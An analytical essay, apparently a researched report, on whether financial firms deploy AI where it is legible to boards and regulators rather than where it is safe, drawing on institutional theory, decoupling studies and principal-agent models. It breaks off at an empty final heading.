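# Whether organizations deploy AI where it is legible to overseers rather than where it is safe

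## What does it mean to choose an AI use because overseers can understand it?

A bank that adopts artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide what to use it for. It could use a language model to summarize customers' complaints for the staff who answer them, a statistical model to score loan applications, or software to check payments for signs of fraud. Its managers will have to explain the choice to the board of directors and to a supervisor such as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), neither of which runs the system. After the FCA published guidance on AI in October 2026, the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), advised firms to "be ready to evidence" how they meet the regulator's expectations. A manager who expects to have to provide that evidence may lean toward the use that is easiest to explain, even if another use is less likely to cause harm.

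An *overseer* is anyone who must approve, inspect or answer for a firm's AI without running it, chiefly a board, a regulator, or an internal control function such as risk management. An *AI use* is one system applied to one task in one firm, so a language model that summarizes complaints and drafts contracts counts as two uses. A use is *legible* when an overseer can easily understand, document and check it with existing tools and categories. It is *safe* when its expected harm is low. Expected harm is the probability of each harm times its size, summed over everyone affected.

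A less reliable AI use can be the safer one, as some invented figures show. Suppose the complaint summarizer garbles one complaint in a hundred, and each garbled complaint costs a customer £50 in delayed redress. Over 10,000 complaints, the expected harm is £5,000. Suppose the loan model wrongly refuses only one applicant in a thousand, but each wrong refusal costs the applicant £3,000. Over 10,000 applications, the expected harm is £30,000. The summarizer errs ten times as often but causes one-sixth of the expected harm. It is probably also harder to explain, since supervisors have examined loan scores for decades and nobody can trace exactly why a language model chose one phrase over another.

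### From the forest to the firm

The political scientist James C. Scott gave legibility this sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of how governments simplify the societies they rule. In one of his first examples, officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber, and therefore revenue, a forest would yield. This was hard to calculate for forests of mixed species and ages, so foresters cleared them and planted a single species in even rows, whose yield they could estimate from a few measurements and a table. The first planting grew well, but later ones did badly because the clearing had removed the undergrowth and soil life that the trees depended on, which the officials' tables didn't record.

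Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, applies the idea to AI. Land registers, surnames and company charters let courts and tax offices identify the people and businesses they deal with, and she describes the narrow AI of the years before 2022, such as systems for credit and hiring decisions, as "highly legible to the state". Well-identified businesses ran these systems inside products and processes that regulators already knew. General-purpose language models do not fit this arrangement well. In 2023 Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national registry for the most advanced models, and they set its threshold at the point where the state loses visibility, rather than where they thought the danger starts. This is sensible for a registry, but it means that registration does not show whether a model is safe.

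The word changes somewhat when it moves from forests to regulated firms. In Scott's story the state does the simplifying and the forest has no part in the matter. A firm does much of the simplifying itself: it writes the documentation and sorts its systems under the regulator's headings. It can also decline to adopt a use that it could not explain, and here the concern about selection begins. The motive is easy to see. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that firms with inscrutable systems may be unable to meet basic compliance and oversight obligations. (A firm may also document one practice and follow another, a gap that sociologists call decoupling, but that concerns what happens after the choice.)

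Other writers use the term more narrowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines legibility as the capacity to represent an AI agent's plans, tool choices and intermediate reasoning in terms that people can follow. An agent is a system that plans steps and acts through other software. The document distinguishes legibility from auditability, which is only the ability to reconstruct what the agent did. A bank's supervisor usually wants some of both, in a familiar format. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026), which builds on Scott, draws a distinction that is more useful for the present question, between showing that a process followed its protocol and showing that the decision was wise. Overseers can check the first far more easily than the second, so an AI use can become very legible in its compliance with protocol while its effects on people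 stay obscure.

### What overseers look at

Board members and supervisors seldom examine an AI system directly and instead read records about it. The most basic record is the *AI inventory*, a list of the AI a firm uses, from which directors learn what AI they are responsible for. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed that every financial institution keep a complete, current inventory that includes AI from outside suppliers, according to Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that, under the same proposal, the board and senior management would together be responsible for the adequacy of the firm's controls on AI risk.

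Inventories suit some systems better than others. A credit scorecard adds up points for facts about a borrower, and *Recursive Governance* (2026) notes that a bank can know its inputs, calculation and outputs on the day it registers the model. An agent built on a language model may act differently on identical instructions and may call on other agents to do part of the work. Its inventory entry can also become outdated, as *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) points out, because the agent may read new data or trade more often after a change of prompt or model.

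The firm usually gives each entry a *materiality* rating, which is its own judgment of how much the use matters to its decisions, customers and finances. The rating determines how much scrutiny the use receives. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out principles for UK banks that calculate their capital requirements with approved internal models. It has these banks sort models into tiers by materiality and complexity, according to a summary at JD Supra. Canada's banking supervisor likewise ties the depth and frequency of review to a risk rating.

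A model's materiality is different from its safety. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US banking agencies issued on April 17, 2026, uses "model risk" to mean the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and is concerned with risks to the bank. Wrongly refusing a loan harms the borrower but may barely affect the bank's accounts. The agencies base materiality on a model's exposure (for instance, the size of the portfolio it affects) and its purpose, and they generally treat a model that helps meet regulatory requirements as riskier than one that does not. The rating therefore partly reflects the model's role in regulatory compliance. Singapore's proposal counts harm to customers, which brings the rating closer to safety, but it also counts complexity, including the model's opacity. Under that proposal, an opaque use can receive a higher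 rating than a transparent one that does the same damage. A study that uses such ratings to hold risk constant while varying legibility would confuse the two, because the ratings partly reflect legibility.

The closest examination most systems get is *independent model validation*, in which people who did not build the model test whether it performs as expected. The US agencies divide this work into three parts: examining the design and its assumptions, comparing the outputs with what later happened, and monitoring the model as conditions change. They add that reviewers need the authority to force changes as well as the skill to recommend them. Validation is harder when a bank buys a product from a supplier, because the bank may never receive the code, data or methodology behind it. Third-party AI has reached 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms, according to the latest survey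 by the Bank of England and the FCA (Wraight, 2026).

Validation can produce evidence of safety, at least where outcomes are measurable and reviewers look beyond the bank's own losses. The wider governance paperwork is weaker evidence. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reviews the common frameworks and concludes that they can show a firm is well organized to handle AI risk, with people in charge and rules in place. They don't establish whether a given agent the firm uses works reliably.

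### Legible and safe are different properties

Preferring legible uses of AI can be harmful because legible uses are not always safe. The table gives one kind of use for each combination of legibility and safety. The placements are rough judgments, since nobody has computed the expected harm of these uses across everyone they affect.

| | Lower expected harm | Higher expected harm |
|---|---|---|
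| **Legible** | A decision tree that routes incoming forms to the right office | Risk scores for defendants who seek bail |
| **Not legible** | A language model that summarizes internal documents for staff | AI agents that trade or make payments on their own |

Using a decision tree to route forms is ordinary process automation. An overseer can read the tree's rules, and a clerk who receives the wrong form forwards it.

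Bail scores, by contrast, are legible to overseers even when the supplier keeps the formula secret. An identifiable court uses a named product for a defined decision, and outsiders can compare the scores with what defendants later did. Yet Hadfield recounts that in 2016 the news organization ProPublica alleged that such software was biased. Researchers still disagree about the allegation, but a wrong score can do serious harm by keeping a person in jail.

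The language model that summarizes documents is in the opposite position. It is a foundation model, a large, broadly trained model that firms adapt to many tasks, and its workings are hard to explain. Yet firms tend to give such models minor jobs. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms rated 71% of their foundation-model uses as low in materiality, compared with 62% of all their AI uses. These self-ratings have the limits described above, but a poor summary that an employee can check against the original clearly does less damage than a wrong bail decision.

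Autonomous trading and payment agents are opaque and could cause large losses. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that they could amplify market volatility and liquidity pressures, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). One concern is that agents at different institutions may respond to similar information at the same time. A supervisor who inspects one bank's agent would miss that risk even if they understood the agent perfectly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee asks for further work on agents in payments and financial markets in the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

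### Two claims

The *selection claim* is that firms choose AI uses for their legibility more than for their safety. People who find it plausible often have a weaker form in mind, in which legibility merely influences the choice, so that a bank prefers the use it can explain when other things are equal. This would surprise few people who have sat on a risk committee, and it need not be a fault, because reviewers can find errors in a system they can check. The strong form holds that legibility outweighs risk, so a firm choosing between a clear but more harmful use and an obscure but less harmful one will tend to choose the clear one. Only the strong form supports the charge that firms deploy AI where it is legible *rather than* where it is safe.

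The *attention claim* is that firms' choices lead overseers to focus their effort where it prevents less harm. This does not follow from the selection claim, because a supervisor who knew that banks put forward their most presentable uses could examine other uses instead. Misplaced effort also would not be enough to prove that firms' choices had caused it. Overseers might neglect harm to customers because materiality ratings put the bank's losses first, and they would do so even if firms chose their AI uses at random.

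### Three tests

Comparing AI uses that are equally risky but differ in legibility can test whether legibility affects firms' choices at all. For example, two models for the same loans might make the same errors about the same borrowers, but one is a scorecard and the other combines several hundred small decision trees. If banks keep choosing the scorecard, and cost and staff skills do not explain it, the weak form gains support. But a manager may not see the two models as equally risky, because they may suspect that the obscure one hides errors nobody has found yet. Preferring the scorecard is then a judgment about safety, with legibility as the evidence for it.

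The reverse comparison holds legibility constant and varies risk. A bank might use the same type of scorecard, with the same documentation, to set small overdraft limits and to decide on mortgages. If adoption falls as the possible harm to customers grows, firms are giving weight to risk, and the more weight they give it, the less plausible the strong form is. If adoption does not respond to harm, and the first comparison has shown that it does respond to legibility, the strong form is much more plausible. The confounding factor here is money, because mortgage decisions matter more to the bank as well as to the borrower, and a firm may accept more risk for a greater reward.

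Both comparisons require inferring motives from a pattern of choices. Watching how firms respond when the scope of oversight changes gives more direct evidence, because the rules change on a known date while the systems' risks stay the same. Two such changes are under way. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance and generally excluded banks with $30 billion or less in assets. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, Singapore's final guidelines of October 2026 instead cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, with oversight requirements in force from October 2027 and controls over a system's life cycle a year later. If the selection claim is right, banks in Singapore should drop or delay opaque uses as those dates approach, including harmless ones, but leave equally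 risky, legible uses alone. If they cut back equally on both, the burden of compliance is the more likely cause.

The American change is a weaker test of banks' preferences than it looks. The agencies say that failure to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism, and they still expect banks to govern the excluded systems by other means. If a bank carried on as before, we would therefore learn little about what it had wanted all along.

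A count of low-risk uses passes none of these tests on its own, although counts are the easiest evidence to find. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) finds that four of the five most common AI uses in the industry are back-office functions. This could be because firms keep to what they can explain to a board, because they keep AI away from customers, where mistakes do harm, or because back-office work is plentiful and cheap to automate. The count omits the uses that firms turned down, so readers cannot compare them with the uses firms adopted, and a single year's figure cannot show a response to a new rule. Where the count is based on materiality, firms have also rated the risk themselves, knowing that a low rating brings a lighter review.

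## Why do organizations adopt practices that look right to outsiders?

Counting AI uses does not show why firms chose them, so it helps to know whether firms have a general reason to favor practices that outsiders can recognize. Sociologists have proposed such a reason since the 1970s, mostly to explain why schools, hospitals and city governments set up departments and write policies. Their argument needs some adjustment before it applies to a bank choosing between two AI uses.

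### Formal structure and daily work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, drew on studies of organizations at work, which kept finding that staff broke the rules and managers left decisions unimplemented. Most theorists of the time held that organizations draw up formal structures, such as charts of offices and written procedures, because these coordinate complicated work efficiently. If the formal structure often does not control the work, there must be another reason why it spread.

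Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations adopt these practices because doing so brings legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept them as proper organizations. Laws, professions and public opinion carry shared ideas about what a well-run organization has, such as a personnel department or a safety office. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether they improve results, not because they are false. An organization with the expected features can more easily get loans, staff and public money, while one without them is open to charges of negligence. For example, a No Smoking sign helps protect a company from such a charge whether or not anyone enforces it.

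In another of their examples, which is closer to AI, companies commission econometric analyses of their plans, though perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes them. The analyses reassure investors in advance, and if a plan fails, managers can cite them to show that they decided prudently. A bank's report explaining its loan model can serve the same purpose. The report may also be accurate and useful, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether it is.

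General rules often don't suit particular cases. A conventional treatment may make little sense for a given patient, and a government curriculum may not suit a particular class. An organization that defies such rules risks losing support, but following them exactly can make its work worse. Meyer and Rowan argue that many organizations therefore *decouple* their formal structure from their daily work, keeping the structure but letting the work differ from it. Managers leave technical work to loosely supervised professionals and replace hard goals with easier ones, so that a hospital is accountable for treating patients rather than curing them.

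Decoupled organizations, whose formal policies differ from their actual practices, try to keep inspection ceremonial because close inspection would expose the difference. Outsiders often cooperate. According to Meyer and Rowan, accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies accept credentials and vague goals at face value because this gives them a steadier relationship with the organization than checking would. This is a problem for anyone relying on overseers to discover weak AI controls, since some overseers prefer not to check.

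Appearances matter less where outsiders can judge the product. Meyer and Rowan contrast car makers with schools, noting that a customer can inspect each car but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. AI uses differ in the same way. A bank soon hears from its customers if its fraud detector misses a stolen card, but it may never learn that its complaint summarizer regularly leaves out the angriest passages, so we should expect appearances to matter more for the summarizer.

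Meyer and Rowan offered propositions for others to test and took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse. They even suggested that displays of confidence can be productive, because people who publicly commit to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make it succeed.

### How firms come to resemble one another

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organizations in the same field are so alike. They called the tendency *isomorphism* and traced it to three pressures:

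- **Coercive** pressure comes from bodies that an organization depends on, above all the state. A bank in Singapore that compiles an AI inventory because the Monetary Authority expects one is responding to coercive pressure.
- **Mimetic** pressure comes from uncertainty. An insurer that cannot tell which uses of a language model will pay off may copy a rival's tool for summarizing claims.
- **Normative** pressure comes from shared professional training. Risk managers who learned their trade on credit models take the same tests and templates from bank to bank, and apply them to AI.

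These pressures are hard to tell apart from the outside, and similarity between organizations does not prove that any of them caused it. Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review of four decades of this research, *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, treats isomorphism (organizations becoming alike) as a possible result of a practice's spread, not its cause. Two banks may use AI to check identity documents simply because the same supplier sold them both a good product.

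Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983) separated some of these explanations in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* by tracing the spread of civil service reform through American cities from 1880 to 1935. Under the reform, cities filled jobs by examination instead of handing them out as political favors. It spread quickly in states that required it and slowly in states that left the choice to cities. Where cities could choose, their characteristics at first predicted whether they would adopt the reform, which suggests that early adopters were dealing with problems of their own. Later, the same characteristics no longer predicted adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that by then the reform had become part of what people expected of a proper city.

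Their conclusion depends on a correlation that disappeared, but it could have disappeared for reasons other than legitimacy. Late adopters may have seen that examinations worked elsewhere. The adoption dates also do not show who actually got the jobs. Still, researchers could use the same design for AI. If banks' fraud losses predicted early adoption of a fraud detector but not late adoption, the late adopters were probably following the field. That would be evidence that outsiders influenced the choice of a use, but not that the banks preferred legible uses.

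Imitation can also spread good practice. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* (Haunschild and Miner, 1997) examined when this happens, using companies' choice of investment bank to advise them on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. It distinguished copying what many firms do, copying firms of a certain kind (large ones, for instance) and copying what seems to have worked. All three occurred, but companies copied what had worked only when the results were highly conspicuous. Uncertainty made them more likely to copy the common choice, but no more likely to copy the successful one. This is discouraging for AI, because imitation should help the industry avoid failures that make the news, such as a chatbot insulting a customer, sooner than those that don't, such as a loan model wrongly refusing a few more borrowers each month.

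### Policies that firms announce and do not carry out

The clearest evidence of decoupling comes from finance. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large US corporations were under pressure to show that they had their managers under control. One accepted way was a stock repurchase program, in which a company buys back its own shares to return cash that its managers might otherwise waste. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed such programs for six years and found that some companies announced them but did not carry them out. Decoupling was more likely where top executives had power over the board, and where the company's leaders had reason to know, from experience or from their contacts, that a firm could announce a program without following through.

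Unfulfilled repurchase programs were more common under powerful executives. A company can have innocent reasons for not buying, since an announcement usually permits a repurchase without requiring it, and the share price may rise until the purchase no longer makes sense. But a rising price does not easily explain the link to executive power. Boards are overseers, and weak boards apparently made it easier for companies to announce a policy and not carry it out.

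Buybacks are also unusually easy to study, because both the promised and the actual purchases are measured in money. The equivalent test for AI would compare a firm's policy with its system logs. If the policy requires a person to accept each AI recommendation before it takes effect, the logs might show whether staff spend two minutes or two seconds on each one.

A gap between policy and practice need not be deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Among firms under identical pressures, policy and practice diverged in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordinating across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unintended. A bank's head office may sincerely adopt a rule on AI that each branch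 interprets differently.

Structures that firms adopt for show can eventually change what the firms do. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) cites earlier reviews that found symbolic adoption tends to become substantive. In one example, policy and practice rarely diverged once companies had used training to make an ethics code part of daily work. The same could happen with AI. A head of responsible AI who was appointed to please investors may take the job seriously, and critics can hold the firm to its published principles. A policy that is empty today is therefore weak evidence of how the firm will behave in five years.

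### Rules that firms follow without reaching the goal

Bromley and Powell (2012) argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that growing demands for accountability and transparency push organizations to do what their policies say. But an organization can carry out a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose, which is called *means-ends decoupling*. Bromley and Powell expect this where the link between means and ends is hard to see. They say it makes internal structures more complicated, leads to endless reform, and often diverts resources from an organization's core goals.

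Wijen argues that reducing one kind of decoupling can cause the other. He studies voluntary sustainability standards, such as fair-trade labels, which operate in what he calls opaque fields, where causes are tangled, practices vary widely from place to place, and outsiders cannot easily observe what firms do. Some firms in these fields do not know how to comply, and others only pretend to comply. Standard setters respond with specific, uniform rules, strong rewards and penalties, and a list of best practices. These measures improve compliance, but uniform rules overlook side effects, suit some places badly, and stop firms from trying better solutions that the standard setters had not thought of.

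Wijen's main example is the ban on child labor in many sustainability standards. A farm can comply fully, and an inspector can verify that it has. Yet critics of Fairtrade reported that small farmers feared the ban would reduce family income and so make their children less likely to go to school. Wijen suggests that where families are very poor, a standard that limited children's hours and tasks and required employers to provide schooling might protect children better, though compliance would be much harder to inspect.

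His argument is conceptual, and the evidence he cites on sustainability standards is mixed. Some studies found benefits, others found modest effects, and some found no effect or a negative one. A conflict between compliance and goals could explain this, but so could poor enforcement. He also does not think the conflict is equally strong everywhere. He notes that strict drug tests in competitive athletics need not interfere with fair play, because the field is relatively transparent.

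AI in finance has much in common with Wijen's opaque fields, which include financial stability. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so it cannot directly count its wrongful refusals. Applicants may not know that a model was involved. The same model may also have different effects at banks with different customers. An overseer who cannot measure harm under these conditions can still check whether the firm has written an explanation.

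The invented loan model and complaint summarizer from the previous section show how a bank could then go wrong in good faith. Suppose that the bank's risk committee can approve only one of them this year, and that under its rules no system goes live unless staff can explain its individual outputs. The loan team produces honest, accurate explanations. The summarizer's team admits that it cannot, and the committee approves the loan model. Everyone has followed the policy, and the bank has picked the use with six times the expected harm. (A fuller comparison would subtract the mistakes that loan officers and complaint handlers make without AI, and this might reverse the ranking. The explanation rule does not require anyone to make that comparison.)

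For this reason, means-ends decoupling fits the selection claim better than the older kind does. A firm with an empty explanation policy has deceived its overseers, and a better inspection could catch it. A firm like the one in the example would pass that inspection because the rule measures the wrong thing, so someone has to estimate harm to detect the problem. In research on corporate social responsibility, *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly calls for researchers to move from studying whether companies carry out their activities to studying how those activities affect the environment and society.

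### What ethics staff in technology firms report

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is one of two interview studies that have looked for decoupling inside companies that build AI. The lead author interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible-AI teams. These teams lacked authority even though their colleagues were friendly to them. Companies organized work around product launches, so an ethics fix that might delay a launch risked never being made. They also rewarded staff based on metrics, which did not capture harms that had been prevented. Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on to get things done. The paper also cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented.

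Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 US professionals and found ethics work somewhat better established. Staff had often succeeded in making ethics part of release procedures, documentation and reusable tools, but these practices had a limited effect on the products. Staff could persuade product teams by arguing that a change would help with regulation or improve product quality. They had trouble winning support for other concerns, including harms that were still speculative. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics".

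This comes closer to supporting the selection claim than anything in the older literature, because it suggests that firms act on the risks they can describe in a regulator's terms. Ahlawat and colleagues also cite research on engineers who sometimes altered their systems to use a fairness toolkit's metrics, even where those metrics did not apply. But in both cases the product already existed. The interviews show which problems firms fixed but don't show which AI uses they chose or turned down.

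The samples are also a reason for caution. Ethics staff see the cases they lost and may underrate a product manager's good reasons for refusing. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Most importantly, the interviewees worked for technology companies, which faced few binding rules on AI in 2023 and 2024, whereas supervisors have examined banks' models for years. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that future regulation may help close the gap they found.

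Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, expects close to the opposite: as regulation grows, firms may look better governed while losing control of their AI. He distinguishes *governance formalization*, the visible committees, policies and roles, from *governance control*, the actual ability to change or stop a system, and gives four mechanisms by which they could come apart:

- **Fragmented authority:** a lending system may answer to technology, compliance, legal, data and operations teams at once, so that none of them clearly decides.
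- **Symbolic expansion:** firms add bodies such as advisory committees that have no veto.
- **Externalized control:** the firm remains accountable for a system that its supplier can alter.
- **Authority paralysis:** with responsibility spread so widely, staff hesitate to intervene.

Frimpong calls his propositions exploratory. He presents no measurements and does not test whether regulation causes any of these effects. Some of the mechanisms could operate without regulation, since banks buy AI from outside suppliers for reasons of cost and skill. A test might compare similar firms before and after a new rule and record how long each takes to switch off a faulty model. If firms with more committees took longer after the rule, that would support his hypothesis; if they became faster, that would support Ahlawat and colleagues' hopes for regulation.

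### From written policies to chosen uses

Institutional theory predicts that firms answering to the same overseers will adopt similar written AI policies, whatever the risks of their systems. If so, the spread of firmwide AI policies is weak evidence of how those firms use AI.

Decoupling also gives a reason to doubt that firms choose AI uses for their legibility. If a firm can easily keep its practice separate from its stated policy, it has no need to choose legible uses. A bank whose supervisor reads only its AI policy can write a good one and then run whatever is most profitable, however opaque. Legibility should affect the choice only where overseers examine individual systems, for example by questioning entries in the inventory or approving a model before launch. The demand for transparency that Bromley and Powell describe could therefore make firms more honest about their AI and also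 more inclined to choose AI that is easy to present.

The preference for legible uses should also be weaker where harm is easy to measure. A bank can defend an opaque fraud detector by its results if the errors show up in next month's losses. If nobody can count the errors, the bank has little to show an overseer except an explanation of how the detector works. The theory therefore supports the strong form of the selection claim mainly where overseers examine each use but cannot observe its effects, although the managers who choose the uses also have their own incentives.

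Organizations seeking legitimacy may adopt opaque AI. Meyer and Rowan noted that accepted techniques, whether or not they are efficient, mark an organization as "appropriate, rational, and modern". A board that fears falling behind may want a language model because competitors have one, even if none of its members can explain how it works. Researchers can distinguish imitation from a preference for legibility by tracking how popular but opaque uses spread. If firms mainly imitate one another, these uses should spread through the whole industry. If firms mainly choose what they can explain, these uses should spread more slowly in firms whose overseers examine each system.

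## When would a manager prefer the explainable use to the safer one?

Managers choosing between AI uses have to think about their own careers as well as the firm. Managers who cannot explain a system to the risk committee may lose the project or their next promotion. If a system harms customers, the customers bear part of that harm, and the firm may never learn of it. A small model shows when the worry about explaining a system outweighs the worry about harming customers.

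### Blame and harm

Suppose a manager must choose between two uses that would earn the firm the same amount. The manager picks the one with the lower value of

b + qh

Here b is the blame the manager expects for being unable to explain the use, h is the use's expected harm to everyone affected, and q is the share of that harm that falls on the firm. Blame and harm are measured in the same unit, for instance £10,000. The model counts the firm's losses as the manager's own, although most managers care less about the firm's losses than about their own.

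Use A is easier to explain than Use B (b = 1 versus b = 3) but more harmful (h = 5 versus h = 2).

| Share of harm that falls on the firm (q) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 3.5 | A |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | A |
| 2/3 | 4.33 | 4.33 | Either |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | B |

The manager is indifferent between A and B when 1 + 5q = 3 + 2q, or q = 2/3. More generally, the manager picks A whenever q is smaller than the extra blame from B divided by the extra harm from A. At q = 0.5, choosing A spares the manager 2 units of blame, while the firm bears only half of the 3 extra units of harm and customers and other outsiders bear the rest.

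Any difference in b is enough for the weak form of the selection claim, in which legibility influences the choice. The strong form also requires a low q. Two managers who dread awkward questions equally could therefore choose differently if only one works where customers can sue. A large enough difference in blame outweighs even full liability. If B brought 5 units of blame instead of 3, for example, the manager would pick A even if the firm paid for all the harm.

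In the earlier invented example, the loan model causes £30,000 of expected harm and the complaint summarizer £5,000. If the bank bears a tenth of any harm, choosing the loan model raises its expected cost by only £2,500. A manager might well accept that cost on the bank's behalf to avoid an hour of questions about the summarizer.

In the model, blame is separate from harm, which is realistic only when overseers ask their questions before launch. A manager then has to explain the use whether or not it hurts anyone. If overseers ask only after an accident, a safer use also brings fewer questions, so B, the safer use, could have the lower expected blame. Approval before launch therefore favors explainable uses more than an investigation after an accident does.

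### What moves the firm's share and the manager's blame

Liability raises q by making the firm compensate the people it harms, but only those who know they were harmed and can prove it. A bank may therefore pay in full for a fraud detector's mistakes and almost nothing for a loan model's. Insurance lowers q again unless the insurer charges riskier firms more, so that the firm pays for the expected harm in advance. An insurer that cannot measure the risk might instead ask for documentation, which would raise b for the obscure use.

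Delay also lowers q. A firm that discounts future costs at 10% a year values £100 of harm in five years at about £62 today. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years may discount it much further, because they will probably have left before anyone can hold them responsible. They would be blamed for a missing explanation much sooner, at the next committee meeting.

Rules on personal accountability, such as those the UK applies to senior managers in finance, can lead a manager to prefer either use. If the regulator judges managers by whether they took reasonable steps, good records are their best defense, and b rises for any use they cannot document. If it penalizes them for the damage itself, they bear more of the harm, and q effectively rises. The same rule may do both, so knowing that it exists is not enough to predict which use a manager will prefer.

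### Rewards for work that an employer can measure

Managers also decide how their teams spend their time. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom studied employees whose employer can measure only some of their tasks. Their first example is paying teachers according to test scores, which critics feared would push creative thinking out of lessons in favor of drilling the basic skills on the test. In AI governance, documentation resembles the basic skills because anyone can count completed templates, while the search for unreported harms is much harder to measure.

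In the formal setup, an employee chooses how much effort to put into each task, written as a list t = (t₁, …, tₙ). This effort has a personal cost C(t) and brings the employer a benefit B(t). The employer does not see the effort, only signals x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is what the effort produces on average and ε is random error with covariance matrix Σ. The wage is αᵀx + β, a fixed sum β plus a rate of pay α for each signal. Since the employee dislikes risk to a degree r, uncertain pay has a cost too. The best contract for the two of them together maximizes

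B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

given that the employee will choose whatever effort is personally best at those rates.

Now let task 1 be documentation and task 2 be safety work, which earns no bonus because nobody can measure it. Suppose the employee's fatigue depends only on total hours. The employee will then do some of each only if the last hour of each brings the same gain. Any bonus for documentation breaks this balance, so all the hours go to documentation. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employee does not mind risk.

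The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus. Suppose an analyst at a bank is happy to work 40 hours a week on a salary. If the bank asks her to spend 15 hours on documentation and 25 on testing, she does, because she has no reason to prefer another split. If the bank then pays her £5 extra for each hour of documentation, and she cares only about pay and effort, she spends all 40 hours on documentation, perhaps plus some overtime, and does no testing.

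Real tasks are rarely such perfect substitutes. For the general case of two tasks, where the second is unmeasurable but the employee still does some of it, the best bonus for the first is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task, and σ₁² is the error in measuring the first. The most important term here is C₁₂, which measures how much harder or easier it becomes to do more of one task when you do more of the other. If documentation makes safety work harder, perhaps because both need the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink. If documentation makes safety work easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should grow. For example, an analyst who has to write down where a loan model's training data came from may notice that the data leave out the self-employed, in which case rewarding documentation also promotes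 safety.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A bank could pay a bonus to the people who write documentation and only a salary to those who test for harm. But it has less control over outside rewards. If a supervisor approves well-documented uses sooner, the bank cannot remove that reward, however much effort it draws away from testing.

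The theorem concerns hours within a job, and applying it to the choice of AI uses requires also assuming that managers pick documentable uses partly to earn the reward for documentation. The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is also remote from AI. For example, electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure, as the theory predicts.

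### Answering for the process or for the result

Psychologists distinguish *process accountability*, which is accountability for how people reach a decision, from *outcome accountability*, which is accountability for what happens as a result. A demand for explanations is mostly process accountability and adds to b in the model, while a penalty for harm is outcome accountability and adds to q.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when having to justify oneself improves judgment. Accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People think most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason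 to ask, want accuracy, and care more about the process than about a particular outcome.

Explanation rules meet the condition about process but may fail the one about unknown views, because a bank knows before it chooses a system that its supervisor likes explanations. In the experiment in *Do the Right Thing*, account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than what was most accurate.

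Later work has been more favorable to outcome accountability. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Contrary to the warnings from earlier experiments, they found long-term benefits from holding people responsible for outcomes when conditions were uncertain and changing. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* notes that the earlier experiments also paid little attention to what employees infer from a form of accountability about how their evaluators see them.

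Outcomes are easy to judge in a forecasting tournament because each event either happens or doesn't, and every forecaster gets a score. An overseer who cannot count how many applicants a loan model wrongly refuses may have to judge its decision process instead.

### How often managers protect themselves

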